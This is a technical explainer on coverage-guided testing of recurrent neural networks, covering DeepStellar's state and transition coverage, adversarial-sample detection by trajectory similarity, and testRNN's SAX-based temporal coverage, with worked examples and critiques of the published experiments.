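A useful criterion should rise more when a test suite gains inputs that cause errors than when it gains harmless ones. To check for this, Du and colleagues started with 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed perfectly. They added either 1,100 slightly perturbed copies or 1,100 adversarial copies, each designed to make the network output one of eleven commands. Producing the adversarial copies took about 12 days on four graphics processors.

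| k, m | Criterion | Originals | With perturbed copies | With adversarial copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | Basic state | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3, 10 | Basic transition | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6, 10 | Basic state | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6, 10 | Basic transition | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

With the coarser grid, the perturbed copies raised state coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones. Only transition coverage and the finer grid separated the two groups in the expected direction. Some perturbed copies caused small transcription errors, so the two groups do not exactly match correct and incorrect behaviour.

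The MNIST results are weaker evidence. Adding 10,000 adversarial images raised the LSTM's basic state coverage from 54.6% to 81.8%. Du and colleagues did not add 10,000 harmless images for comparison, so the rise could come simply from having a hundred times as many images.

### Generating tests

Both versions use the coverage scores to decide which mutants to keep as new seeds. In the 2018 speech experiments, Du and colleagues allowed at most one change each to the volume, speed and clarity of a recording, so that accumulated distortion would not make it unintelligible to people. They started from 100 recordings and ran the tool for 12 hours on each of four grids with k = 3. State coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2% with m = 10, and from 5.5% to 28.4% with m = 100. Du and colleagues report these as increases of 65.5% and 416.4% and conclude that the tool works better with finer grids. The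 gains are much closer in percentage points, at 17.1 and 22.9, and most of the difference between the percentage increases comes from the lower starting score with m = 100.

The later paper compares coverage guidance with alternatives. Du and colleagues ran each strategy for six hours on 100 MNIST images that both networks classified correctly, rotating, shifting, stretching or otherwise altering them. They used k = 3 and m = 10 and averaged the results over five repetitions. DeepTest, an older tool, unrolls the network and uses neuron coverage.

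| Network | Guidance | State coverage | Transition coverage | Unique adversarial samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | State | 97.78% | 53.43% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | Transition | 97.78% | 96.43% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | None (random) | 86.23% | 73.88% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.35% | 26.23% | 300 |
| GRU | State | 95.87% | 42.80% | 69,777 |
| GRU | Transition | 96.04% | 93.89% | 35,228 |
| GRU | None (random) | 88.78% | 71.82% | 19,738 |
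| GRU | DeepTest | 68.98% | 21.32% | 244 |

Both kinds of guidance found more failures than random testing. State guidance found 39 times as many on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU, mainly because random testing found nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM. The paper does not explain why.

Higher coverage did not reliably mean more failures. On the LSTM, state guidance found twice as many failures as transition guidance, although both reached the same state coverage and transition guidance reached far higher transition coverage. Random testing also reached higher transition coverage than state guidance but found only a small fraction as many failures. The experiment therefore supports using new cells to choose seeds, but it gives little reason to treat final transition coverage as a measure of how many faults the tests have exposed.

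The size of the seed pool may explain part of the result. On the LSTM, state guidance covered about 270 cells beyond those covered by the original images, so at most about 270 mutants could have joined the pool by reaching a new training cell. Transition guidance added about 5,000 transitions, which allows a much larger pool. With fewer seeds, the tool selects each one more often, so a few seeds that fail easily could produce many of the failures. Du and colleagues do not group the failures by cause, so we cannot tell from the counts whether this happened. All 87,596 failures come from the same 100 images, an average of 876 per image, so the number of distinct weaknesses is probably much smaller.

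### Comparing two runs

DeepStellar also uses the cells to measure how similar two runs are. It takes the Jaccard index of the cells they visit, which is the number of cells that both runs visit divided by the number that at least one of them visits:

```
State similarity       =  |S_x ∩ S_y| / |S_x ∪ S_y|
Transition similarity  =  |D_x ∩ D_y| / |D_x ∪ D_y|
```

Here x and y are the two inputs and ∪ combines two sets. Both measures range from 0, when the runs share nothing, to 1. Run 1 and run 2 of the four-cell example share two of four cells, s0 and s1, so their state similarity is 0.5. They share one of four transitions, s0 → s1, so their transition similarity is 0.25. Two different runs can have a state similarity of 1, because the sets don't record the order or number of visits.

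Du and colleagues illustrate the measures with recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature". With k = 3 and m = 5, the state similarity is 0.71 and the transition similarity is 0.64. The two trajectories start close together and separate towards the end, where the sentences differ.

The main application is to detect adversarial samples while a network is in use. If a network classifies an altered 5 as a 3, the trajectory for that image should differ from those for genuine 3s. The detector therefore compares each new input with reference inputs that have the same predicted answer. For digits, these are 50 training images of the predicted class. For speech, a text-to-speech program reads the network's transcript aloud, and the detector compares that recording with the original. A simple classifier learns which similarity scores indicate an attack.

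### How fine the grid should be

Du and colleagues tested this detector with 13 grids and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen adversarial sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives results for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and for the MNIST LSTM under FGSM, an attack that shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error.

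| k, m | DeepSpeech, state similarity | DeepSpeech, transition similarity | MNIST, state similarity | MNIST, transition similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 49.78% | 67.67% | 77.97% | 79.80% |
| 3, 5 | 69.41% | 85.40% | 86.95% | 85.31% |
| 3, 10 | 89.26% | 85.19% | 90.05% | 89.74% |
| 3, 20 | 85.25% | 50.00% | 89.40% | 92.62% |
| 3, 40 | 50.49% | 50.00% | 90.56% | 93.79% |
| 3, 80 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 96.63% | 93.64% |
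| 6, 10 | 75.82% | 50.00% | 89.81% | 86.68% |
| 6, 40 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 85.94% | 92.17% |

The paper's abstract describes the best MNIST result as 97% accuracy, but the figure is an AUROC, which measures ranking rather than the share of correct decisions at a particular threshold.

On speech, the detector fails when the grid cells are either very wide or very narrow. To illustrate with digit images, suppose two genuine 3s put one coordinate at 0.31 and 0.34, and an altered 5 puts it at 0.78. If a single cell covers everything from 0 to 1, it can't distinguish the three images. Cells of width 0.25 put the genuine pair together and the altered image elsewhere, as the detector needs. If the cells are 0.01 wide, all three images fall in different cells, so the genuine pair has zero similarity, just like a pair of one genuine and one altered image. When almost every pair of runs scores zero,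 the scores give the classifier nothing to learn from.

Transition similarity fails sooner because two runs share a transition only if they visit the same two cells in succession. With k = 3 and m = 20, state similarity still scored 85.25% on speech, while transition similarity had fallen to 50%.

In their 2018 paper, Du and colleagues viewed fine grids more favourably. They made 10,000 slightly altered recordings and computed the state similarity of each to its original. With k = 3 and m = 10, more than 90% of the values were at least 0.3. With m = 100, more than 85% were below 0.1. They concluded that finer grids distinguish inputs better. A fine grid does separate nearly all inputs, but it also makes a recording that differs from its original only in volume look almost as different as an unrelated one. The later results show that this is a problem when the task is to tell harmless differences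 from harmful ones.

For digits, by contrast, state similarity scored best at m = 80, which Du and colleagues do not explain. One possible reason is that MNIST images have blank margins. If the network reads an image row by row, genuine images begin with the same blank rows and so produce identical hidden states for those rows, which fall in the same cells no matter how fine the grid is. FGSM can alter the blank pixels too, and a fine grid would place the changed states in different cells. Fineness alone does not explain the results, however, because the score fell to 85.94% with k = 6 and m = 40.

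The best grid also depends on the task. When Du and colleagues compared perturbed recordings with their originals, the similarity between runs correlated most strongly with the difference in transcripts at k = 6 and m = 10. The correlation was −0.54 for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, where a negative value means more similar runs had more similar transcripts. At k = 6 and m = 40 it was only −0.06. The best grid here is finer than in the detection experiment, probably because a perturbed recording resembles its original more closely than a synthetic voice resembles a human speaker.

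Du and colleagues name the choice of grid as a major threat to the validity of their results, but they offer no rule for choosing one. The problem is common among coverage criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews a proposal by Yuan and colleagues that a criterion should preferably need no hand-set values.

### How well the chain represents the network

The experiments test whether the chain helps find and detect failures, but not whether it models the network accurately. One standard measure of accuracy is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which an extracted model and the network produce the same output. Fidelity can't be measured for DeepStellar's chain because the chain has no outputs.

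In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a probabilistic model that predicts the network's answer. They grouped hidden states with k-means, wrote each training run as a string of cluster numbers ending in a label such as "positive", and fitted an automaton with probabilities on its transitions. To predict the label for a new film review, they followed the network's clusters through the automaton and chose the label it was most likely to reach. They added clusters until fidelity, the rate at which the automaton agreed with the network, was high enough or time ran out. On two collections of film reviews, fidelity was between 86% and 95%. The automaton still needs the network's hidden states, so it cannot replace the network, but the result shows that a few clusters can preserve most of what determines the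 answer. There is no comparable figure for DeepStellar's cells.

In *Marble*, Du, Li and colleagues (2020) later replaced the fixed grid with regions fitted to estimate how often a network's output changes when a synonym replaces one word. They start with a single region and split it wherever the hidden states inside differ too much in this respect. For one network that classifies news titles, an estimate takes 0.03 seconds per title, while an earlier tool, POPQORN, averaged 52.8 minutes per title on the 42 titles it could finish. But 33% to 45% of the transitions in new titles were missing from Marble's model. This shows how incomplete a list of transitions from training data can be, although Marble's transitions are more numerous than DeepStellar's because they include the input word.

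The chain's transition probabilities also depend only on the current cell. In the four-cell example, the chain gives the route s0 → s1 → s0 a probability of 1/4, although none of the three runs took it. Runs that reached s1 from s0 went next to s1, s2 or s3, and the only run that stayed in s1 then went to s0. The chain merges these two situations, but Dong and colleagues' automaton can keep them separate, because it can represent one cluster by several states if what follows depends on how the run got there.

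A simple way to detect the problem is to square the table of transition probabilities, which gives the chain's predictions for two moves ahead, and compare the result with the recorded two-move frequencies. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this test to sequences of discrete states from language models, with shuffled sequences as a baseline. It also checks whether the data are better fitted by a chain in which the next state depends on the previous two. The second check can be essential. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) generated 15 sets of runs from a chain with two-step memory and fitted one-step chains to them. A test based on how long runs take to reach a given state accepted all 15 one-step chains, while a direct comparison of one-step and two-step models rejected them all. Du and colleagues report neither check.

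Basic coverage does not use the probabilities, but it has a related limit because it counts nothing longer than a single transition. Suppose a network fails only after the sequence s1 → s1 → s0. A test suite with the runs s0 → s1 → s1 → s2, s0 → s1 → s0 and s0 → s1 → s3 → s3 covers all six recorded transitions and scores 100% on every state and transition criterion, but it never produces that sequence.

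## How testRNN turns a hidden-state curve into a word

testRNN measures coverage over longer sequences than DeepStellar's single transitions. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a paper they later retitled *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, reduce the hidden state to one number per step. They cut a window of steps into a few equal segments and give each segment a letter. The letters form a word, and temporal coverage is the share of all possible words that a test suite produces.

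### One number per step

testRNN adds up the positive entries of an LSTM's output h_t, adds up the negative entries, and takes the absolute value of the total:

```
ξ⁺_t  =  sum of the positive entries of h_t
ξ⁻_t  =  sum of the negative entries of h_t
ξ_t   =  |ξ⁺_t + ξ⁻_t|
```

The values of ξ_t (the Greek letter xi) over successive steps form a curve, which is all that temporal coverage uses. Adding the two sums together undoes the split between them, so ξ_t is simply the absolute value of the sum of all the entries. Very different hidden states can therefore have the same ξ:

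| Hidden state | Positive sum | Negative sum | Total | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.5, 0.2) | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (−0.9, 0.5, −0.2) | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0) | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The first two states are exact opposites and have the same ξ only because of the absolute value. The first and third have the same total even before the absolute value is taken. In the fourth, two strongly active units cancel, so ξ is the same as for the all-zero state in which every run begins.

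Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) kept the two sums separate in an earlier visualisation tool, described in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They computed both sums for each cluster of related hidden units, because positive and negative values generally carry different meanings. In a network that classifies sentiment, a unit that takes a positive value for praise will very likely take a negative one for criticism. They also used the sign of the total to characterise what a cluster was storing. testRNN discards this sign, so favourable film reviews that drove the total to +5 would produce the same curve as hostile ones that drove it to −5.

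The total also depends on the sign of each LSTM unit, which is arbitrary. Negating the weights that compute a unit's new content and all the weights applied to its output flips the unit's sign but leaves the network's answer to every input unchanged. Flipping the second unit turns (0.9, −0.5, 0.2) into (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and raises ξ from 0.6 to 1.6. Two networks that behave identically can therefore get different temporal coverage from the same tests. DeepStellar's grid avoids this problem because principal components adjust to such a flip, so the same hidden states still share a cell.

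ξ needs no fitted projection, is easy to plot, and leaves only one dimension to divide into letters. That makes it practical to follow the curve over many steps. How much relevant information ξ keeps depends on the network, and the coverage score does not measure it.

### Symbolic aggregate approximation

The method for turning the curve into letters comes from data mining, where researchers search large collections of measurements for similar patterns. Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007), in *Experiencing SAX*, describe symbolic aggregate approximation, or SAX, which converts a series of n numbers into a word of w letters:

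1. Normalise the series by subtracting its own mean from every value and dividing by its own standard deviation. The result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Cut the series into w equal segments and replace each by its average.
3. Give each average a letter according to the range it falls in.

Lin and colleagues choose the ranges so that each letter should be equally common. They assume that normalised values follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and place the breakpoints so that every range covers the same area under the curve. For three letters the breakpoints are −0.43 and 0.43. An average below −0.43 becomes a, one from −0.43 up to 0.43 becomes b, and anything higher becomes c. For four letters the breakpoints are −0.67, 0 and 0.67.

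SAX also defines a distance between words:

```
MINDIST(Q, C)  =  √(n/w) · √( Σ_j dist(q_j, c_j)² )
```

Here q_j and c_j are the letters in position j of the two words. Identical or neighbouring letters have distance 0, because the averages they represent could be almost equal, even if a breakpoint separates them. For letters further apart, the distance is the width of the gap between their ranges. With three letters, the distance between a and c is 0.43 − (−0.43) = 0.86.

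This distance never exceeds the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two normalised series. Within a segment, the sum of squared differences between the series equals the number of points times the squared difference of the averages, plus a remainder that cannot be negative. Averaging therefore cannot increase the distance. Replacing the averages with letters cannot increase it either, because an average in range a and one in range c must be at least 0.86 apart.

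For example, suppose two series of 20 values have the words acbab and cabab. The words differ by an a-to-c gap in each of the first two positions, so MINDIST is √4 × √(0.86² + 0.86²), or about 2.43. The normalised series must be at least that far apart. If one series is the query, a search for matches within a distance of 2 could safely discard the other by comparing only their words.

### A worked example

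testRNN keeps SAX's segments and letters but changes the normalisation. It averages ξ over each segment first. It then subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, both taken from the training set instead of from the curve itself:

```
z_j  =  (average of ξ over segment j − μ) / σ
```

The following curve is invented. It has 20 steps and five segments, and the training set has μ = 5 and σ = 2.

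| Steps | Values of ξ | Average | Normalised | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2.0, 2.6, 3.4, 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | a |
| 5–8 | 5.2, 7.2, 8.0, 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.9 | c |
| 9–12 | 6.2, 5.4, 4.8, 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.1 | b |
| 13–16 | 3.8, 3.0, 3.0, 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.8 | a |
| 17–20 | 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 | b |

The word is acbab, the same word as in Huang and colleagues' illustration. It shows that the curve started low, rose to a peak, and dipped again before a partial recovery, but not what happened within each segment. The first letter would still be a if the first four values came in a different order or were 0, 0, 0 and 12, so a brief spike can disappear from the word.

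When a window does not divide evenly into segments, SAX splits individual points between them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a guide to testRNN and related tools, gives an example that uses steps 4 to 24 of a clothing-image classifier. Dividing these 21 steps into five segments gives 4.2 steps per segment, so the window's fifth step counts for 0.2 in the first segment and 0.8 in the second.

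### What the normalisation keeps

If μ and σ are fixed in advance, scaling before averaging gives the same result as scaling afterwards. The difference between SAX and testRNN therefore lies in where the two constants come from. SAX takes them from each series, which removes the series' overall level and the size of its swings (its amplitude). testRNN applies the same constants to every curve, so both remain visible. Changing the example curve shows the effect:

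| Curve | testRNN's normalised averages | testRNN's word | SAX word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0, 0.9, 0.1, −0.8, 0.2 | acbab | acbab |
| Every value raised by 2 | 0.0, 1.9, 1.1, 0.2, 1.2 | bccbc | acbab |
| Every value halved | −1.75, −0.8, −1.2, −1.65, −1.15 | aaaaa | acbab |

SAX gives all three curves the same word because they have the same shape. This suits its purpose, since Lin and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare series with different levels and amplitudes. In a network, however, a hidden state that stays close to zero may indicate that the input has barely affected it, so a tester has reason to distinguish the third curve from the first.

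SAX's normalisation would also make some words impossible. The segment averages of a normalised series must average zero, so they cannot all be below −0.43, and no ordinary series can produce aaaaa. With three letters and five segments, 32 of the 243 words are impossible for the same reason, so a coverage criterion based on all 243 words could never reach 100%. testRNN's normalisation does not impose this limit, although the network itself may still be unable to produce some words.

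Nearly constant curves are also a problem for SAX. Lin and colleagues give the example of 31 zeros and a single 0.0001. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns the 0.0001 into a value above 5, so noise looks like a large event. They therefore give every segment the middle letter when the standard deviation is below a chosen limit. testRNN doesn't need this exception because it computes σ from the whole training set, so a flat curve stays flat.

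### How often each letter appears

SAX's equal-probability breakpoints produce equally common letters only if the averages follow the standard normal distribution. But averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. Butler and Kazakov (2012), in *Creating a level playing field for all symbols in a discretization*, measured this effect on several kinds of data. For random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation fell to 0.44 for averages over five points and 0.23 for averages over 20 points. With three letters, the middle letter, b, should then take about two thirds of the five-point averages and 94% of the 20-point averages, instead of one third.

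The effect depends on how smoothly a series changes. A slow sine wave kept a standard deviation of 0.997 even with 20 points per segment, because neighbouring values were almost equal and averaging them changed little. Among the 12 real series that Butler and Kazakov tried, the standard deviation fell the most for heart-rate data, to 0.07, and stayed at 0.99 for a currency exchange rate.

Their remedy is to normalise again after averaging. They tested this on each real series with four segment lengths and with alphabets of five and ten letters, 96 cases in total. In 80 of them, the second normalisation left the letter frequencies at least as close to equal as before. The number of cases in which a statistical test found no significant departure from equal frequencies rose from 4 to 29. testRNN gets a similar benefit by scaling the averages instead of the original values, because σ then already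 reflects the shrinkage.

In the other 67 cases the frequencies were still significantly unequal even with the remedy. Normalising changes the mean and standard deviation of the data but not the shape of their distribution, and only one of the 12 series passed a test for normality. Huang and colleagues nevertheless infer that their segment averages follow the standard normal distribution from the fact that they normalised them.

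There is reason to doubt this for ξ, because ξ cannot be negative. Suppose the total of the hidden entries followed a normal distribution centred on zero and each segment were one step long. Taking absolute values would fold the negative half onto the positive half. After normalisation, a would account for 41% of the letters, b for 30% and c for 29%. Longer segments would usually reduce the imbalance.

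Huang and colleagues also mention the more flexible option of fitting a distribution to the training data and dividing the range accordingly. Bountrogiannis, Tzagkarakis and Tsakalides (2021) take a similar approach to SAX itself in *Distribution Agnostic Symbolic Representations for Time Series Dimensionality Reduction*. They regard the assumptions of normally distributed data and equally likely letters as restrictive, and propose two methods that derive the ranges from the data.

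Even if all letters were equally common, some words would be more common than others. If a high segment is usually followed by another high one, ccccc will appear far more often than cacac, whatever the breakpoints. Ordinary inputs will therefore cover some words quickly and others hardly ever, though this does not invalidate a coverage score.

### The distance that testRNN leaves out

testRNN does not use MINDIST. The guarantee would still hold for curves scaled by μ and σ, since its proof does not depend on where those constants come from. But temporal coverage asks only whether a test suite has produced a word, and any two different words count as two separate conditions.

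This can exaggerate small differences. If the last normalised average in the example rose from 0.42 to 0.44, the word would change from acbab to acbac and coverage would increase. The MINDIST between the two words is 0, which is consistent with the curves being almost identical. Conversely, two curves with final averages of 0.44 and 3 can have the same word, because both averages map to c, and then the second curve does not increase coverage. testRNN does use a distance when it searches for a missing word, measured from a curve's segment averages to the ranges of the target letters.

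### Three coverage criteria

In the notation for the formal definition, Γ is the alphabet, w is the word length, T is the test suite and word(x) is the word that input x produces. The test conditions are all the strings ℓ₁ℓ₂…ℓ_w in which every letter ℓ_j belongs to Γ. There are |Γ|^w of them, so:

```
Temporal coverage  =  |{word(x) : x ∈ T}| / |Γ|^w
```

Huang and colleagues define two simpler criteria beside it. Boundary coverage looks for extreme values at individual steps, and step-wise coverage looks for large changes from one step to the next. The tool can apply the criteria to several of an LSTM's internal vectors. In the published experiments, boundary coverage uses f̄_t, the average of the forget gate's entries at step t, and step-wise coverage uses Δξ_t, the change in the hidden output since the previous step:

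```
Boundary coverage   =  share of steps t at which some x ∈ T has N(f̄_t) ≥ α_B
Step-wise coverage  =  share of steps t at which some x ∈ T has N(Δξ_t) ≥ α_S
```

N rescales each quantity so that the thresholds α_B and α_S can lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues set them to 0.8 and 0.6. A high forget-gate average means the network is retaining most of its memory, and a large change in the hidden output suggests that the current input matters to the result.

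Suppose a window has four steps and one test has rescaled forget-gate averages of 0.5, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.6. The test meets the boundary conditions for the second and third steps, which gives 50% boundary coverage. A single test can meet several boundary or step-wise conditions, but it produces only one word. In the tutorial by Berthier and colleagues, the 21-step window has 21 boundary conditions, 21 step-wise conditions and 243 words, so full temporal coverage needs at least 243 tests.

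### The first version of the tool

testRNN originally worked differently. In June 2019, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, described a tool with "cell", "gate" and "sequence" coverage, the forerunners of step-wise, boundary and temporal coverage. Cell coverage measured change by comparing the positive and negative sums separately:

```
Δξ_t  =  |ξ⁺_t − ξ⁺_(t-1)| + |ξ⁻_t − ξ⁻_(t-1)|
```

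If the hidden state moves from (0.9, −0.5, 0.2) to its opposite, (−0.9, 0.5, −0.2), both sums change by 0.6 and Δξ_t is 1.2, but the single number ξ_t stays at 0.6.

Sequence coverage also used separate sets of words for the positive and negative sums. It could therefore distinguish these opposite states if the difference was large enough to change a letter. It did not track which positive word occurred with which negative word.

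The first version gave every step its own letter instead of averaging over segments. In the handwritten-digit experiment, for example, Huang and colleagues used steps 19 to 24 and two letters, so each word had six letters. This preserved the exact step at which the curve rose or fell. But the number of possible words grew exponentially with the length of the window, and the 50-step window they suggest for longer inputs would have 2^50 possible words even with two letters. Averaging over segments made the word length independent of the window length but lost detail within each segment.

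### Which criterion is strongest?

Huang and colleagues argue that boundary and step-wise coverage are weaker than temporal coverage, meaning that any test suite's coverage rate on the weaker criterion is at least as high as on the stronger one. They reason that a word records how the values at different steps relate to each other, which boundary coverage does not account for, while step-wise coverage leaves out boundary values. They consider boundary and step-wise coverage incomparable. They also rank neuron coverage as weaker than temporal coverage, DeepStellar's basic state coverage as weaker than boundary coverage, and its basic transition coverage as weaker than step-wise coverage.

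The argument depends on "ideal parameter settings", and Huang and colleagues warn that the ordering can fail with other settings. They do not specify the ideal settings, but a natural choice would be to give each step its own letter, apply all three criteria to the same curve, and align the breakpoints with the thresholds. With these choices, a suite that produces every word includes high values at every step and jumps from low to high between every pair of neighbouring steps. Full temporal coverage therefore implies full boundary and step-wise coverage. The reverse is not true, since a single test with the word ccccc would meet every boundary condition in a five-step window while covering only one of the 243 words.

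This argument holds for full coverage but does not establish the ordering of coverage rates. Under the same settings, a suite that produces every five-letter word made only of a and b covers 32 of the 243 words, so its temporal coverage is 13%. Its boundary coverage is 0% because no value reaches the top range. Even a single test produces a word, whether or not it crosses a threshold. Similarly, in the published results, 2,000 tests of a network that predicts a property of molecules scored 4% on temporal coverage and 0% on the other two criteria.

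With the published settings, even full temporal coverage does not guarantee boundary coverage. Temporal coverage is computed from the hidden output and boundary coverage from the forget gate, so a test suite could produce all 243 words without the forget gate ever reaching its threshold. A segment average can also hide whether the curve rose suddenly or gradually, a difference step-wise coverage is meant to detect.

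Huang and colleagues' comparison with DeepStellar has a similar gap. They reason that DeepStellar's Markov chain is an abstraction of the hidden-state curves, but its cells come from several principal components, which a single total does not determine. Two tests with identical ξ curves can therefore visit different cells, so high scores on testRNN's criteria do not guarantee high scores on DeepStellar's.

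## Choosing alphabet size, word length and window

In testRNN's published setting, three symbols and five segments give each test one of 243 possible words. Huang and colleagues kept both numbers fixed throughout and did not report how other values would change the results. They had used both two and three symbols with the first version of the tool, but did not compare them. We therefore have to work out the effects of other settings from arithmetic, small examples and research on SAX.

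### Four quantities

| Quantity | What it controls | testRNN on digit images |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet size, \|Γ\| | How finely the letters divide the height of the curve | 3 |
| Word length, w | How many averages describe the curve | 5 |
| Window | Which steps of the input the word describes | Rows 4 to 24 of 28 |
| Steps per segment | How many steps each average combines | About 4 |

The number of steps per segment is the window length divided by the word length, so a tester can freely choose the alphabet size but only two of the other three parameters.

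The number of possible words depends only on the alphabet size |Γ| and the word length w. Each of the w positions can hold any of |Γ| letters, which gives |Γ|^w words. Doubling the window to 42 steps would leave the count at 243, but each letter would then average over about eight steps instead of four. Doubling the word length as well would keep each average at about four steps but raise the count to 59,049.

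How many tests would it take to produce every word? Suppose that there are M words and that each new test is equally likely to produce any of them. Once k words have appeared, the next test produces a new one with probability (M − k)/M, so the average wait is M/(M − k) tests. Adding up the waits from k = 0 to k = M − 1 gives:

```
Expected tests  =  M · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)
```

For three words this is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5 tests.

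| Symbols | Segments | Possible words | Expected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 130 |
| 3 | 5 | 243 | 1,480 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 7,700 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 683,000 |

The last few words account for many of the tests. With 243 words, the final one takes 243 tests on average, while the first 170 together take about 290. The figures in the table are the lowest possible, because the expected number of tests is higher when some words are more likely than others.

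### Rare words and unreachable words

On the digit network, Huang and colleagues generated 100,000 random mutants from 100 training images and covered only about 170 of the 243 words (70%). If all words were equally likely, 290 tests would have been enough for that coverage. A targeted search with 100,000 tests covered all 243 words, so the roughly 73 that the random mutants missed were possible but rare.

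This comparison is valid only if the experiment used the usual setting. Huang and colleagues say they fixed the symbols for all experiments. They do not restate the window for this one, but the scores on the other two criteria indicate it, because each of those criteria has one condition per step. The scores of 14%, 38%, 57% and 67% are multiples of 1/21, which matches a window of 21 rows. The corresponding scores in their experiment on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training) are multiples of 1/28. That experiment apparently used all 28 rows, so its words are not directly comparable with the others.

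Some words occur more often than others even in ordinary data. The 100 training images covered 24% of the words before any mutation, whereas 100 independent draws from equally likely words would cover about 34% on average. In another experiment, 200 images covered 34%, compared with an expected 56%.

One reason is that the curves are smooth. A recurrent network builds each hidden state partly from the previous one, so a high segment tends to follow another high segment. Suppose the first letter is equally likely to be a, b or c, and each later letter repeats the one before with probability 0.8 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.1. Then aaaaa has probability 1/3 × 0.8⁴, or about 14%, while acaca has probability 1/3 × 0.1⁴, or one in 30,000. All three letters are still equally common overall, but 48 of the 243 words change letter at every position, as acaca does, and collecting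 those alone would take about 134,000 tests on average.

Smooth curves can produce long runs of the same word. Lin and colleagues moved a window of 32 readings along a space shuttle recording, one reading at a time, and found one word that recurred in the next 401 windows. In the digit network, Huang and colleagues observed that the hidden state changes little towards the bottom of the image, by which point the network's answer is usually settled. Words that end with a large change should therefore be especially rare.

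Smoothness may not explain the whole shortfall. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, 100,000 independent tests would cover about 99% of the words, not 70%. Random mutants are not independent, because each is a slightly altered copy of one of 100 images and its curve probably stays close to the original's. Ten times as many mutants therefore provide much less than ten times the variety. In a separate experiment with 200 starting images, 10,000 random mutants already covered 66%.

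Some words are unreachable, at least for certain inputs. The film-review network reads 500 steps, and zeros fill the space before a shorter review. Huang and colleagues used steps 400 to 500, so for a 60-word review the first 41 steps of the window are padding. The network has read only zeros up to that point, so its hidden states there are the same for every such review. The first two segments lie within the padding, which fixes the first two letters and leaves at most 3³ = 27 possible words. A mutation tool that substitutes synonyms cannot reach the other 216 words unless it makes the review longer.

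A single test that produces a word proves that the word is reachable, but no number of failed tests can prove that it is unreachable. If a word has not appeared in N independent tests, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 100,000 tests the bound is 0.003%, and it applies only to that way of generating tests. On the other three networks, even targeted search did not produce some words, so it is unclear whether those words are rare or unreachable.

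### What each segment averages away

The same five-letter word describes very different amounts of input in the four networks:

| Network | Window | Steps in window | One letter averages about |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 to 24 | 21 | 4 rows of pixels |
| IMDB film reviews | 400 to 500 | 101 | 20 words |
| Molecules, written as text | 60 to 80 | 21 | 4 characters |
| UCF101 videos | 1 to 11 | 11 | 2 frames |

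Twenty words can hold a whole sentence, including the one word that decides whether a review is favourable. Suppose that the training set has mean μ = 5 and standard deviation σ = 2, as in the earlier worked example. The letter b then covers segment averages from 4.14 to 5.86. In one 20-word segment, ξ stays at 4.6 for twelve words. The thirteenth word is "horrible" and raises ξ to 7.6, after which the extra 3 halves at every step:

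| Word in segment | 1–12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | 4.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.35 | 4.98 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 4.65 | 4.62 |

The jump is one and a half standard deviations, but the segment average rises only from 4.6 to 4.9, so the letter is still b. If ξ stayed at 7.6 instead of fading, the average for this segment would be 5.8, which is also b, and the next segment would be c. A lasting change would therefore appear one letter late, and the brief one would not appear.

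testRNN's step-wise coverage can register such a jump. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, "horrible" and "fun" cause larger changes than "movie" and "had". But the step-wise condition records only that a large change happened at that step, not the pattern before and after it.

An event that raises the curve by A for L steps within an s-step segment raises the segment average by A × L/s. The average must rise by 0.43σ to get from the middle of the range for b to c. An event of height 1.5σ must therefore last at least six steps in a 20-step segment, two in a four-step segment and one in a two-step segment.

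Bountrogiannis and colleagues derive how much of a curve's variation remains after averaging. For normally distributed values with variance 1 and segments of m steps,

```
Variance of the averages  =  (1 + (m − 1) · ρ̄) / m
```

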